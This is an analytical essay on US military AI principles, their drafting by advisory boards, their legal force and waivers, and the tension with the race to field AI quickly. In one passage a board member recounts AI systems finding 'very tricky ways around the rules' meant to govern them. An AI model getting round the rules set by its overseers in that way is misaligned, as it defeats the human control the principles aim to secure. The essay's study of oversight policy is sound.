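# Whether Military and Government AI Reliability Principles Restrain Capability Races

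## What the principles say and what a capability race is

Since 2019 defence ministries and governments have drawn up short lists of principles for artificial intelligence (AI) in military and official use. The wording varies, but nearly all include a commitment to reliability, meaning that the government will test its AI systems, the systems will work as intended, and people will be able to stop them when they do not. The main example is the five principles that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) adopted on 24 February 2020.

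Governments make this commitment while also promising to deploy AI faster than their rivals. *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* (Lopez, 2020) reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), made both promises when the Pentagon announced its list. He said that the first nation to master AI would prevail on future battlefields, and that the nation that successfully put AI principles into practice would lead in AI for many years.

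The two promises can conflict. Suppose a ministry has promised to field target-recognition software only after it passes a set of tests, and expects a rival to field something similar in three months. If the tests take four months, the ministry can accept coming second, or it can shorten the tests, waive them, or lower the pass mark. Its choice is a fair measure of whether its promise of reliability restrains anything.

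### The five Pentagon principles

JAIC's *A Closer Look*, which sets out the official text, says the principles cover both combat and non-combat functions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026 that Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI use cases that February. One project GAO described is Maven, which has detected and labelled objects in imagery and video since 2017. The Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee, drafted the principles and explained them at length in its *AI Principles*.

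Under the "responsible" principle, personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use. If software scanning aerial images marks a building as a target, the officer who orders the strike answers for it. The Board reasoned that AI systems are tools without legal or moral agency, so a person must bear the blame, and that a commander can fairly be blamed only if they have enough information about how the system behaves. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Board took it from existing policy on autonomous weapons, and US diplomats had defended it in 2016 by arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon.

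The "equitable" principle commits the department to deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The Board avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage over its adversaries. Its example of bias was promotion software, which will pass over the same kinds of people again if it learns from past promotion records that reflect old prejudices.

To be "traceable", a system needs staff who understand how it was built and how it works, and others must be able to audit its methods, data sources and documents. This might mean keeping a datasheet that records who collected the training images, when and why, and a log of who has used the system. If the software mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers, engineers can check whether the training images contained any fuel trucks.

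A "governable" system does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and lets people disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves. A surveillance drone that strays outside the conditions it was designed for might halt or hand control back to an operator. When drafting the principle, the Board balanced the wish for control against the wish to keep options open. It considered whether every AI system should have a complete off switch, but noted that the military might already use non-AI systems that nobody can recall after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department".

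### What "reliable" means

Under the remaining principle, "reliable", the department's AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and their safety, security and effectiveness will be subject to testing and assurance within those uses "across their entire life-cycles".

The phrase about defined uses comes first because nobody can test a system without knowing what it is for. Software that finds armoured vehicles in daytime satellite images of desert has a defined use, but a general-purpose chatbot open to the whole workforce barely has one. The Pentagon now offers such chatbots through its GenAI.mil project, which is meant to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial models. The Board had warned that defining the domain of use could be extremely hard for some machine-learning systems, especially those that keep learning after deployment.

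Testing and assurance cover safety (harm to the wrong people or things), security (tampering) and effectiveness (whether the system does its job). Assurance is the body of evidence that justifies relying on the system. Mark Esper, the defence secretary who adopted the principles, linked them to the military's "strong history of applying rigorous testing and fielding standards", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The Board, however, judged traditional test methods insufficient for systems that keep learning or behave probabilistically. The principle sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, and it names no official to decide whether a system has passed. The Board thought the level of assurance should match the stakes, from high where lives depend on the system to perhaps none where no life, well-being or property is at risk.

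The words "within those defined uses" mean that a good test result applies only to the uses that were defined. The vehicle finder passed its tests over desert, but those tests don't establish that it works over snow or forest. A commander who wants to use it there needs a new definition of its use and new tests.

The life-cycle clause is potentially the most demanding, because both software and the world in which it operates change after delivery. The Board pointed out that pushing new data to an existing model in effect creates a new model, which then needs checking. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also called itself since September 2025, issued an AI strategy under which the latest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of their public release. A full round of tests on every new model would have to fit within those 30 days or be cut down.

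In June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which governs AI in the national security agencies and provides a newer set of definitions. It requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The table applies each term to the vehicle finder.

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | Example |
|---|---|---|
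| Reliability | The ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | It finds the required share of vehicles in clear daytime images of desert |
| Robustness | The ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended ones | It still finds most of them through dust, or with a damaged camera |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives | Developers can make it prefer missing a truck to marking an ambulance |
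| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct them as needed | An analyst sees that it is making mistakes and suspends it |

The 2020 principle is broader than the 2026 definition of reliability because it also covers security and the whole life cycle. Controllability roughly matches the older term "governable". Robustness extends beyond a system's defined uses, while the 2020 principle requires testing only within them. The Board's draft included robustness under "reliable", but the adopted text replaced it with "effectiveness".

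These definitions make reliability relative to a requirement, so an agency can make an unreliable system count as reliable by requiring less of it. None of the four terms limits how powerful a system may be, so a much more capable model can satisfy all of them. Reducing how often a weapon fails also makes it a better weapon. NSPM-11 extends dependability beyond performance by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces rely, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

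Other institutions adopted similar lists. *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets out six principles for US intelligence agencies, including best practices for "maximizing reliability, security, and accuracy". FedScoop reported that the office wrote them to be consistent with the Pentagon's. The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) gave federal agencies nine principles for using AI outside national security and defence, among them that AI should be "accurate, reliable, and effective". NATO agreed its own list in 2021.

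### Capability races

A capability race is a competition in which each side develops or fields more powerful AI faster because it expects its rivals to do so. An army that buys better software every year is modernising, but it is racing only if it would have bought more slowly or tested for longer without that expectation. Even mistaken expectations can drive a race, since each side acts on its guess about the other.

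The January 2026 American strategy calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". It says that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. It also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. This language is good evidence of what the department's leaders want, but weaker evidence of why they move as fast as they do. The strategy traces the race partly to the pace of commercial innovation in the United States, and the pressure to keep up with domestic suppliers is different from the pressure to keep up with China.

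NSPM-11 is more mixed. Agencies must make the most advanced models available "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, but they must also fund research on reliability and produce standard test methods. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published in the online military journal *Small Wars Journal*, interprets the memorandum as a shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". That reasonably describes the order of priorities, although agencies still have testing duties.

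Whether a principle slows such a race depends on which activity it touches. There are three to keep apart:

- Use is what people do with a system they already have, as when a commander decides whether to rely on the vehicle finder near a town.
- Fielding is the decision to put a system into service, and it is where most tests and approvals fall.
- Development is the making of more powerful systems, including the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

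The "responsible" principle bears most directly on use. The "reliable" principle mainly affects fielding, though its life-cycle clause extends it to use. It is less clear how far the principles cover development. They apply to AI that the Pentagon develops for itself, and the "traceable" principle mentions development by name. But the assurance duty in NSPM-11 applies to technologies that agencies adopt, and a company may well have finished training a commercial model before any military tester sees it. The Pentagon's strategy is to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI, so much of the development it depends on happens outside its own programmes.

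Restraint in one activity may not carry over to another. A ministry can forbid the use of a targeting system in cities and still buy thousands of copies. If it holds back a system that fails its tests, engineers may respond by building a stronger one. But delays in fielding could reduce the money for development if military orders were paying for it. Reliability rules also may not cause delay at all. Faster adoption was among the stated goals of the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, its effort to put the 2020 principles into practice. The reasoning, as GAO explained, was that people hesitate less over systems they trust.

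### Binding force

A principle can concern exactly the right activity and still change nothing, because nobody has to follow it. Binding force is the degree to which a rule obliges someone, and four questions bring it out:

1. Who must obey the rule?
2. Who can waive or repeal it?
3. Who can enforce it?
4. What follows a breach?

The five Pentagon principles apply to the department's own personnel and systems. They do not cover a software company or a foreign army unless a contract, statute or treaty extends them to it. In January 2026, the Department of War created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". A test that Congress has written into law is therefore much safer from being waived than an identical test required only by departmental policy.

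Enforcement might come from a court, a legislature, an auditor or a superior officer, and these differ greatly in what they can compel. NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, and the text of the 2020 principles sets no penalty for breaching them. The White House was stricter with suppliers. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

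A rule with weak answers to all four questions can still be useful. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memorandum with six tenets for carrying out its principles. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But she also said that people building AI tools at the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important. Most of the project officials GAO surveyed had taken at least initial steps to follow them. Conversely, a statute with heavy penalties for using untested targeting software would bind commanders tightly but leave companies free to train larger models.

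## How advisory boards wrote the principles

The Pentagon's five principles began as a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a federal advisory committee made up of outsiders. Under rules Congress set in 1972, such committees normally have to announce their meetings, hold them in public and accept written comments. The transcript in the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) records its chairman, Eric Schmidt, who had previously run Google, telling an audience in Austin that the members "work for free as special government employees".

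An advisory board can only recommend. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that it "does not speak for DoD" and that the Defense Department alone would decide the next step. According to an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the department could accept, modify or reject the proposal. The department modified it. The Board and the department therefore share responsibility for the final text, and comparing the proposal with the adopted version shows what each contributed.

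### From Project Maven to a public vote

In 2018, some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to stop working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-labelling software. Their letter called it "not acceptable" to help the government with surveillance that might have lethal results. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that the Pentagon knew it would depend on Silicon Valley for talent and feared more resistance, so Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Board for ethical principles.

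The Defense Innovation Board's supporting document presented the work as support for the 2019 defence authorisation act, which told the head of JAIC, the Pentagon's AI centre, to help develop ethical and legal policies for AI. But the department requested the work in July 2018, and the president didn't sign the act until August. Klare's explanation fits the dates better. It also fits what JAIC's Jack Shanahan said when the Pentagon adopted the principles. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported him as saying that they were helping to regain support from the technology industry. If that was one of their purposes, the principles were partly a way of getting more engineers to work on military AI.

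The Board then consulted for 15 months. A working group drawn from about 25 organisations, with officials from partner countries, met monthly. The Board planned three rounds of hearings, each with a closed session for invited experts and an open one for the public. The first round, at Harvard in January 2019, had no open session because the federal government shutdown had closed the office that publishes notices of public meetings. The rounds at Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April had both sessions. The Board says it considered the views of more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments.

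The Board also tested the draft on the people who would have to work under it. It held a classified session in which participants challenged the draft, and a tabletop exercise with realistic policy scenarios. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials examined the text for problems it might cause in operations. The Board said their comments helped it protect ethical use without harming the military's effectiveness.

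The Defense Innovation Board voted on the AI principles at Georgetown on 31 October 2019. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list 12 voting members, five of them on the telephone, and an agenda that allotted half an hour to the principles. Most of the discussion concerned the "off switch question", and technical difficulties hampered it. The motion passed with all in favour. Members of the public could speak afterwards for two minutes each, but the rules barred board members from replying.

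The wording of the off-switch requirement changed three times. Klare reported that the text before the meeting required systems to be able to "disengage or deactivate" if they showed unintended behaviour, without saying who or what would trigger this. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist, wanted an explicit switch for a human to press. He told the meeting that he had tried to govern such systems and had seen them find "very tricky ways around the rules". VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* reported that members agreed to require "human disengagement". The version the Board published calls for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", which an automatic cut-out could satisfy on its own. The Pentagon's lawyers made the third change.

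### The draft and the adopted text

Esper adopted the principles in February 2020. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* reports that Shanahan attributed most of the differences from the Board's version to lawyers and said that the "spirit and intent" had survived. The table compares the Board's proposal, phrase by phrase, with the official text in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* for the two principles most relevant to whether a system works and whether anyone can stop it.

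| Principle | Board's proposal | Adopted text | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | "should have" | "will have" | Firmer |
| Reliable | "well-defined domain of use" | "well-defined uses" | Possibly narrower, since a domain usually includes conditions such as terrain and weather |
| Reliable | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" | Narrower on unexpected conditions, wider on doing the job |
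| Reliable | "tested and assured" | "subject to testing and assurance" | Narrower: it promises a process and leaves the result open |
| Reliable | "across their entire life cycle" | "across their entire life-cycles" | Unchanged |
| Governable | "should be designed and engineered" | "The Department will design and engineer" | Firmer, and it names who must act |
| Governable | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | Wider |
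| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | Looser, with no mention of a human |
| Governable | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | Same scope, but escalation is no longer singled out |

The change from "should" to "will" partly reflects who was writing, since an adviser naturally writes "should" and a department announcing its own policy writes "will". But the Board had offered the principles as a goal for the department to set itself, and the adopted text omits that qualification.

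The change to "tested and assured" matters more. If the vehicle finder from the previous section missed half the vehicles in its trials, the department would have subjected it to testing, but nobody could call it assured. The system would fall short of the principle as the Board worded it, but under the adopted wording the department could argue that it had done what it promised. According to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020), officials told reporters that the Pentagon would not field capabilities that did not meet the principles. This partly closed the gap, though a statement at a press briefing is easier to forget than a line in the policy.

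Removing "human or automated" attracted more attention, and Air Force Times thought it might be contentious. Logically, it changed little, because the Board's "or" had already allowed a system that no human could switch off, as long as something automatic could. The lawyers in effect went back to the wording that Hillis had objected to. Dropping "escalatory" also leaves the scope of the duty intact, since unintended escalation is still unintended behaviour, but engineers can no longer tell from the wording which failure to look for first. Klare thought this principle was the one that most concerned arms control specialists, because a system that misreads a crisis could help start a war, possibly a nuclear one.

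The other three principles changed too. Under "traceable", the Board had wanted "technical experts" to understand the systems, and the department broadened this to all "relevant personnel", as Shanahan pointed out. Under "responsible", the Board had made human beings answerable for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI, whereas the final text makes the department's personnel answerable for the first three and omits outcomes. Under "equitable", the department changed "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize" it, but also dropped the Board's limitation to bias that harms people. Some edits strengthened the principles and others weakened them, but the lost words "assured", "outcomes" and "avoid" all concerned results, and the department was readier to promise effort.

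### What became of the 12 recommendations

Most of the Board's practical proposals were in the 12 recommendations it sent with its principles. It asked for benchmarks for measuring reliability, stronger test methods, a ranking of AI uses by risk, and a senior committee to check that projects were consistent with the principles. It also asked for training across the services, several lines of research and an annual conference on AI safety. The February 2020 announcement adopted the five principles and made JAIC the focal point for implementing them. It did not address the recommendations one by one, and their implementation since then has been uneven.

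The Board's first request was for official policy documents "to ensure the lasting nature" of the principles. Esper's adoption of them was a start, and in May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense restated the commitment in a memorandum on Responsible AI to senior leaders. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy did not mention the principles, as Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) observed. The omission does not repeal them, but it suggests they may not last.

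The proposal for a senior committee fared better, at least formally. By February 2020 the Pentagon had an AI Executive Steering Group with a subgroup for implementation, though officials would not tell reporters who belonged to the group or who led the implementation plan. The group's planned work on procurement guidance, technological safeguards, risk mitigation and training overlapped with several of the Board's requests. JAIC also hired an AI ethicist. Shanahan wanted to ask companies how they would meet the principles, but said "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it".

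Work on testing moved slowly. The Board had asked the department to explore benchmarks for AI performance, including comparisons with human performance, and to improve its test procedures or build new ones. In March 2020 the Board listed AI testing among its own upcoming projects. That September, seven months after the Pentagon had promised to test AI systems throughout their lives, the Board approved a further resolution on testing, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Adopts AI Testing, Digital Workforce Recruitment Resolutions* (2020). Shanahan had expected slow progress, calling the creation of the principles "the easy part" in a remark that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles* repeated a month after adoption.

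Four of the 12 recommendations gave the job to JAIC, which the Pentagon folded into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. The Board survived until January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to merge with the older Defense Science Board into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) promised a body built on "speed and clarity". A later department notice said that the new board, by then with 33 appointments, would replace "competing recommendations" with fast and coherent guidance, although competing recommendations are also how outside advisers tell the department to slow down.

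The Board addressed the race directly in one recommendation, asking the Pentagon to study the "competitive and escalatory dynamics" of AI, ways to avoid dangerous proliferation, and possible commitments between nations that would benefit every side. But adopting the five principles did not oblige anyone to do this research.

### Ethical use and competitive advantage

The Board opened its supporting document with the military's need for an advantage over adversaries, which it called central but "not sufficient". It wrote that an advantage gained at the expense of democratic values would be "self-defeating". It meant the principles to help maintain "our technological and ethical advantage", a phrase that treats ethics as another area of competition. The Board noted that China had publicly committed to leading the world in AI by 2030 and that Russia was testing AI in live combat. It concluded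 that the principles were not designed to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

The same document also warns against haste. The Board wrote that time pressure to develop and deploy poorly understood systems could lead to accidents and even to a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can intervene. It suggested studying the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too far. For AI, this might mean limits on the force a system may use or extra authorisation before certain operations. These measures would limit how militaries use AI, but the Board did not suggest that the United States should accept a slower pace of development, even though it had identified haste as a cause of the danger.

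Its recommendation on risk was meant to reconcile the two aims. The Pentagon should sort its uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, adopt mature technology quickly where the risk was low, and apply more scrutiny where the technology was immature or mistakes would be grave. This is sensible, and it would free testers from spending months on software that schedules truck repairs. But it helps least with systems such as new targeting systems, which are high-risk and are also the kind a military most fears its rival will field first.

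*AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, found a conflict within the Board's work. The Board's earlier study of military software had urged the Pentagon to maximise speed and replace strict requirements with flexible lists of features, whereas the AI principles would need careful development and oversight. The commentary asked whether the principles would count as strict requirements or as flexible features, and who would have the authority to settle trade-offs between the two. The Board's documents leave both questions to the department. Speed and reliability do not always conflict. The software study argued that faster updates let programmers find and repair security flaws sooner, although fixing a known flaw is a different task from establishing that a system is fit to use.

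The Pentagon's own announcement had the same two aims. Esper said that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI", and promised responsible and lawful behaviour in the same statement. Project Maven, the programme whose critics had prompted the principles, was still growing. The budget request for fiscal year 2021 included $800 million for Maven and JAIC together, according to Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*.

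### The National Security Commission on AI

A second advisory body took this reasoning further. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the 2019 defence authorisation act to advise lawmakers and the president on AI and national security. The commission had 15 members. Schmidt was again the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair. Like the Board, it could only make recommendations. It was also less open at first. A privacy group sued, and a federal court ruled in June 2020 that the law on public meetings applied to the commission.

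The commission took part in the Board's working group, and the Board consulted Work and two other commissioners, Jason Matheny and William Mark. Schmidt said in 2019 that both bodies' reports were meant to help the United States establish a national AI policy, VentureBeat reported.

The commission's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, gave fuller advice on testing than the five principles do. It told the Pentagon to make testing a continuous part of setting requirements, development, deployment, training and maintenance, and to monitor running systems. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, to provide and regularly update standards and performance measures for AI. Following this advice would have supplied much of the technical detail missing from the Pentagon's sentence on what "reliable" means.

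The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons could be used lawfully if a human authorised their use and the military had designed and tested them properly, and that existing American procedures could ensure this. It also doubted that anyone could verify a ban or that Russia and China would comply with one. The first argument depends heavily on testing, so it is weaker if the tests are poor or commanders waive them. The commission made an exception for nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to affirm that only humans can authorise their use and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

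The commission called for federal funding of non-defence AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and for the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. It wanted the government to provide computing power and data for researchers who could not afford their own. It also proposed about $35 billion in federal investment and incentives for making chips in the United States, with the aim of staying two generations ahead of China. The same advisers who asked for better tests thus also asked for much more of the funding, computing power, data and chips that make AI more capable. They considered these requests consistent because they thought a reliable American system was worth having only if it arrived in time. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, made the same point at a commission conference that July, when he said the United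 States would "compete to win" but would do so "the right way", Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To Responsible AI* (2021) reported.

### Who sat on the boards

An obvious objection is that people who stood to gain from military AI wrote rules that made it easier to buy. Schmidt chaired both bodies, and Inside Defense noted that he was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, when the Pentagon adopted the principles. Kurt DelBene and Milo Medin, who also voted in October 2019, held senior posts at Microsoft and Google. The commission had more industry members in prominent posts, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. In December 2022 all four companies won places on a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Two months earlier, CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in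 AI start-ups while chairing the commission without publicly disclosing the investments, though it found no indication that he had broken ethics rules.

The Board's defenders can point to how widely it consulted. Its list of participants includes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, attended, and so did Klare, who wrote about the result for the Arms Control Association. Michael McQuade, who led the project for the Board, said that it had heard from people "who believe there is no ethical use of AI". Technology executives were also a minority of the 12 people who voted, most of whom came from universities, museums, non-profit groups or smaller firms.

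Not everyone the Board consulted influenced the principles, however. The Arms Control Association had asked for autonomous systems to shut down automatically if they lost contact with their operators, which the principles permit but do not require. In a footnote, the Board acknowledged the calls for a ban on autonomous weapons and referred readers to an appendix on the law of war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had taken part in the consultation, told PBS afterwards that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", because the word "appropriate" could mean so many things. Shanahan defended the broad wording as a way to avoid handcuffing soldiers with restrictions that might soon be out of date.

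The drafting history does not fit a simple account of industry capture. Hillis, an inventor and company founder, made the strictest proposal on the off switch. The department's lawyers, who had no AI products to sell, made the later changes that loosened the text. The Pentagon and the technology companies wanted similar enough things that either's preferences could explain the outcome, and the evidence does not show which did.

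The two bodies' assignments probably mattered more than who served on them. The Pentagon asked the Board for principles to guide the design, development and deployment of AI, and Congress asked the commission how to advance AI for national security. Nobody asked either body whether the United States should develop military AI more slowly. Different members might have insisted on a human off switch, but they would have had the same assignment.

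## What legal force the principles have and who can change them

The Defense Innovation Board's proposal bound nobody until a defense secretary adopted it, and a later secretary can withdraw it. The strength of a rule on military AI depends on the kind of document that contains it. The table lists the main kinds of American documents from weakest to strongest and applies the four questions about binding force to each.

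| Instrument | Who must obey | Who can waive or repeal it | Who can enforce it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory recommendation (the Board's 2019 proposal) | Nobody | Its recipient can ignore it | Nobody | Nothing |
| Strategy | Officials to whom it gives tasks | The secretary | Superiors, mainly through budgets and progress reports | Loss of money or standing |
| Secretary's memorandum (the 2020 principles) | The department's personnel | The secretary or a successor | Superiors; auditors can investigate and publish but cannot compel | Correction, or discipline where the memorandum gave a clear order |
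| Department directive (Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons) | The department's personnel | The secretary, or officials whom the directive names | Superiors, and officials who must approve a system | Refusal of approval, or discipline |
| Presidential memorandum (NSM-25, NSPM-11) | The agencies it covers | The president or a successor; agency heads only where it lets them | The president and White House staff | Orders to correct, or dismissal of the officials in charge |
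| Statute | Whoever it names, including the secretary | Congress, unless the law itself allows waivers | Congress, and courts where someone has a right to sue | Whatever the law provides, which may be nothing |

A document's label is an imperfect guide to its legal force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called his January 2026 document a strategy, but he issued it as a memorandum full of direct orders, which bind the department as much as any other secretary's memorandum does. Wording can also matter more than rank. In May 2021 the Department of Defense (2021) gave its offices 14 days to name members of a working council on Responsible AI, and compliance was easy to check after the deadline. The same memorandum repeats the duty to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but a breach of that duty is much harder to establish.

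Legal rank matters most when rules conflict. A defense secretary can set aside the department's own directive but not a presidential memorandum, and neither the secretary nor the president can repeal a statute.

### Discipline without a right to sue

NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, ends with a disclaimer that it "is not intended to, and does not, create any right or benefit" that any party could enforce in court against the government or its employees. Such disclaimers are routine, and the Biden administration put almost identical words in a footnote to the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

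The clause makes sense if an internal rule is seen as an instruction from a superior to a subordinate. Suppose a colonel orders that nobody use the vehicle finder over snow until testers have checked it there, and a captain uses it anyway. Disobeying a lawful order is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, so the captain could face a reprimand or a court martial. The department could suspend or dismiss a civilian analyst who did the same.

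Suppose the software mistakes a farmer's lorry for an armoured vehicle and the captain has it destroyed. The farmer cannot sue over a breach of NSPM-11, because the captain owed that duty to his superiors, not to the farmer. The clause does not take away constitutional or statutory rights, but a claim based on those rights would have to succeed without relying on the memorandum.

Governments arrange things this way because officials would write fewer and vaguer internal rules if every rule gave somebody a new ground for a lawsuit, and because presidents do not want judges to supervise military operations. But enforcement then depends on superiors, who may want the system in service as badly as their subordinates do. If the colonel shares the captain's worry about what a rival is fielding and lets the shortcut pass, an auditor may criticise them both later, but nobody outside the chain of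 command can make either of them stop.

NSPM-11 also does not make clear which superior is accountable for reliability. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command", but only for the obligations in its paragraph on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The duty to assure that AI is reliable falls on "the national security enterprise" as a whole.

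### From the 2020 memorandum to NSM-25

When the Pentagon announced its five principles, The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) criticized them for giving little detail about how they would apply on the battlefield. "Toothless" was fair in the sense that outsiders could not enforce them. Inside the department, the principles had the secretary's authority, but they gave few orders clear enough for anyone to tell whether they had been broken.

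The 2021 memorandum supplied some of those orders. It dates the adoption of the principles to 21 February 2020, three days before the public announcement. A memorandum does not lapse when its signatory leaves, but staff might reasonably have wondered whether the leaders of the new administration cared about the principles. The deputy secretary reaffirmed them almost word for word and settled their scope. They apply to all the department's AI "of any scale", for both combat and business uses, so no model is exempt because of its size. The memorandum also required a first implementation plan within 90 days and a final one within 150, and it gave the department's inspector general and its director of operational testing seats on the working council.

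In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) made the subject a matter of presidential policy and extended it to every agency that uses AI in a national security system. The memorandum ordered a separate framework to specify which uses were forbidden, which were "high impact" and needed safeguards, and how agencies could obtain waivers (White House, 2024).

The framework prohibited nine kinds of AI use. Some were already illegal, such as using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race or religion. Others added new limits, barring agencies from letting AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone, or removing the human from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

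One prohibition in the framework turned the Pentagon's 2020 wording into a condition for using AI to estimate how many civilians a planned strike might kill and what else it might destroy. It banned this use unless the system had undergone "rigorous testing and assurance" within its "well-defined uses" and across its life cycle, and trained staff exercised "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases come almost unchanged from the "reliable" and "responsible" principles. In 2020 they described how the department would treat its AI, with no stated consequence if it fell short. Under the framework, an agency that had not done the testing could not use the system for these estimates.

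Agencies had to follow minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI, such as identifying people in real time from biometric data for military action. An agency had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives and that its benefits outweighed its risks. It had to test the system in a realistic context, "or else the agency should not use the AI system". A reviewer who had not helped develop the system also had to evaluate it, but only "to the extent practicable". The framework deferred to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

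An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices, but not the prohibitions. The officer had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, gravely damage national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The last ground is broad, and an officer under pressure to keep up with China could probably use it to justify a waiver. But a waiver lasted at most a year before it needed renewal, the officer could not delegate the decision, and the agency's head and the president's national security adviser had to be told within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to publish the number of waivers each year, which, at least on paper, would have made it difficult to waive tests routinely in secret.

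None of this did much to limit the development of more powerful AI, since most of the Biden White House's limits applied to how agencies used AI once they had it. The framework exempted the use of AI for basic and applied research unless the research was meant to produce a particular application for the agency. NSM-25 came closest to restricting developers when it directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before their release, but the testing was voluntary for the companies. The Biden White House also wanted to win the competition, and NSM-25 directed agencies to "accelerate responsible approval" of AI systems.

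### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's regulation of advanced AI, but NSM-25 formally remained in force until June 2026. The Pentagon changed its policy sooner, with a strategy from Hegseth dated 9 January 2026, which the department announced three days later.

In the strategy's best-known sentence, the Department of War ranked the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment, which in a document about AI naturally suggests systems that do what people want. He may have been thinking partly of offices that had not finished coordinating with one another, since elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" to mean consistent with a policy, and the sentence appears in a paragraph on learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates.

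Either way, the sentence states a priority and does not by itself waive anything. The order that follows it directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly the strategy's seven leading projects deploy their systems and to report the results monthly. The strategy also calls for measures of usage and "mission impact", which will partly depend on whether the systems work. It does not call for counts of errors or failures, and a manager whose bosses review speed every month has an obvious reason to cut a long test short.

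The Barrier Removal Board has more legal effect because it can waive "non-statutory requirements", which include the 2020 principles. The strategy does not require the board to give written reasons for its waivers, set end dates for them or publish how many it grants, all of which the Biden framework required when agencies waived its minimum practices. The strategy put the board under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quoted him as saying "speed defines victory in the AI era".

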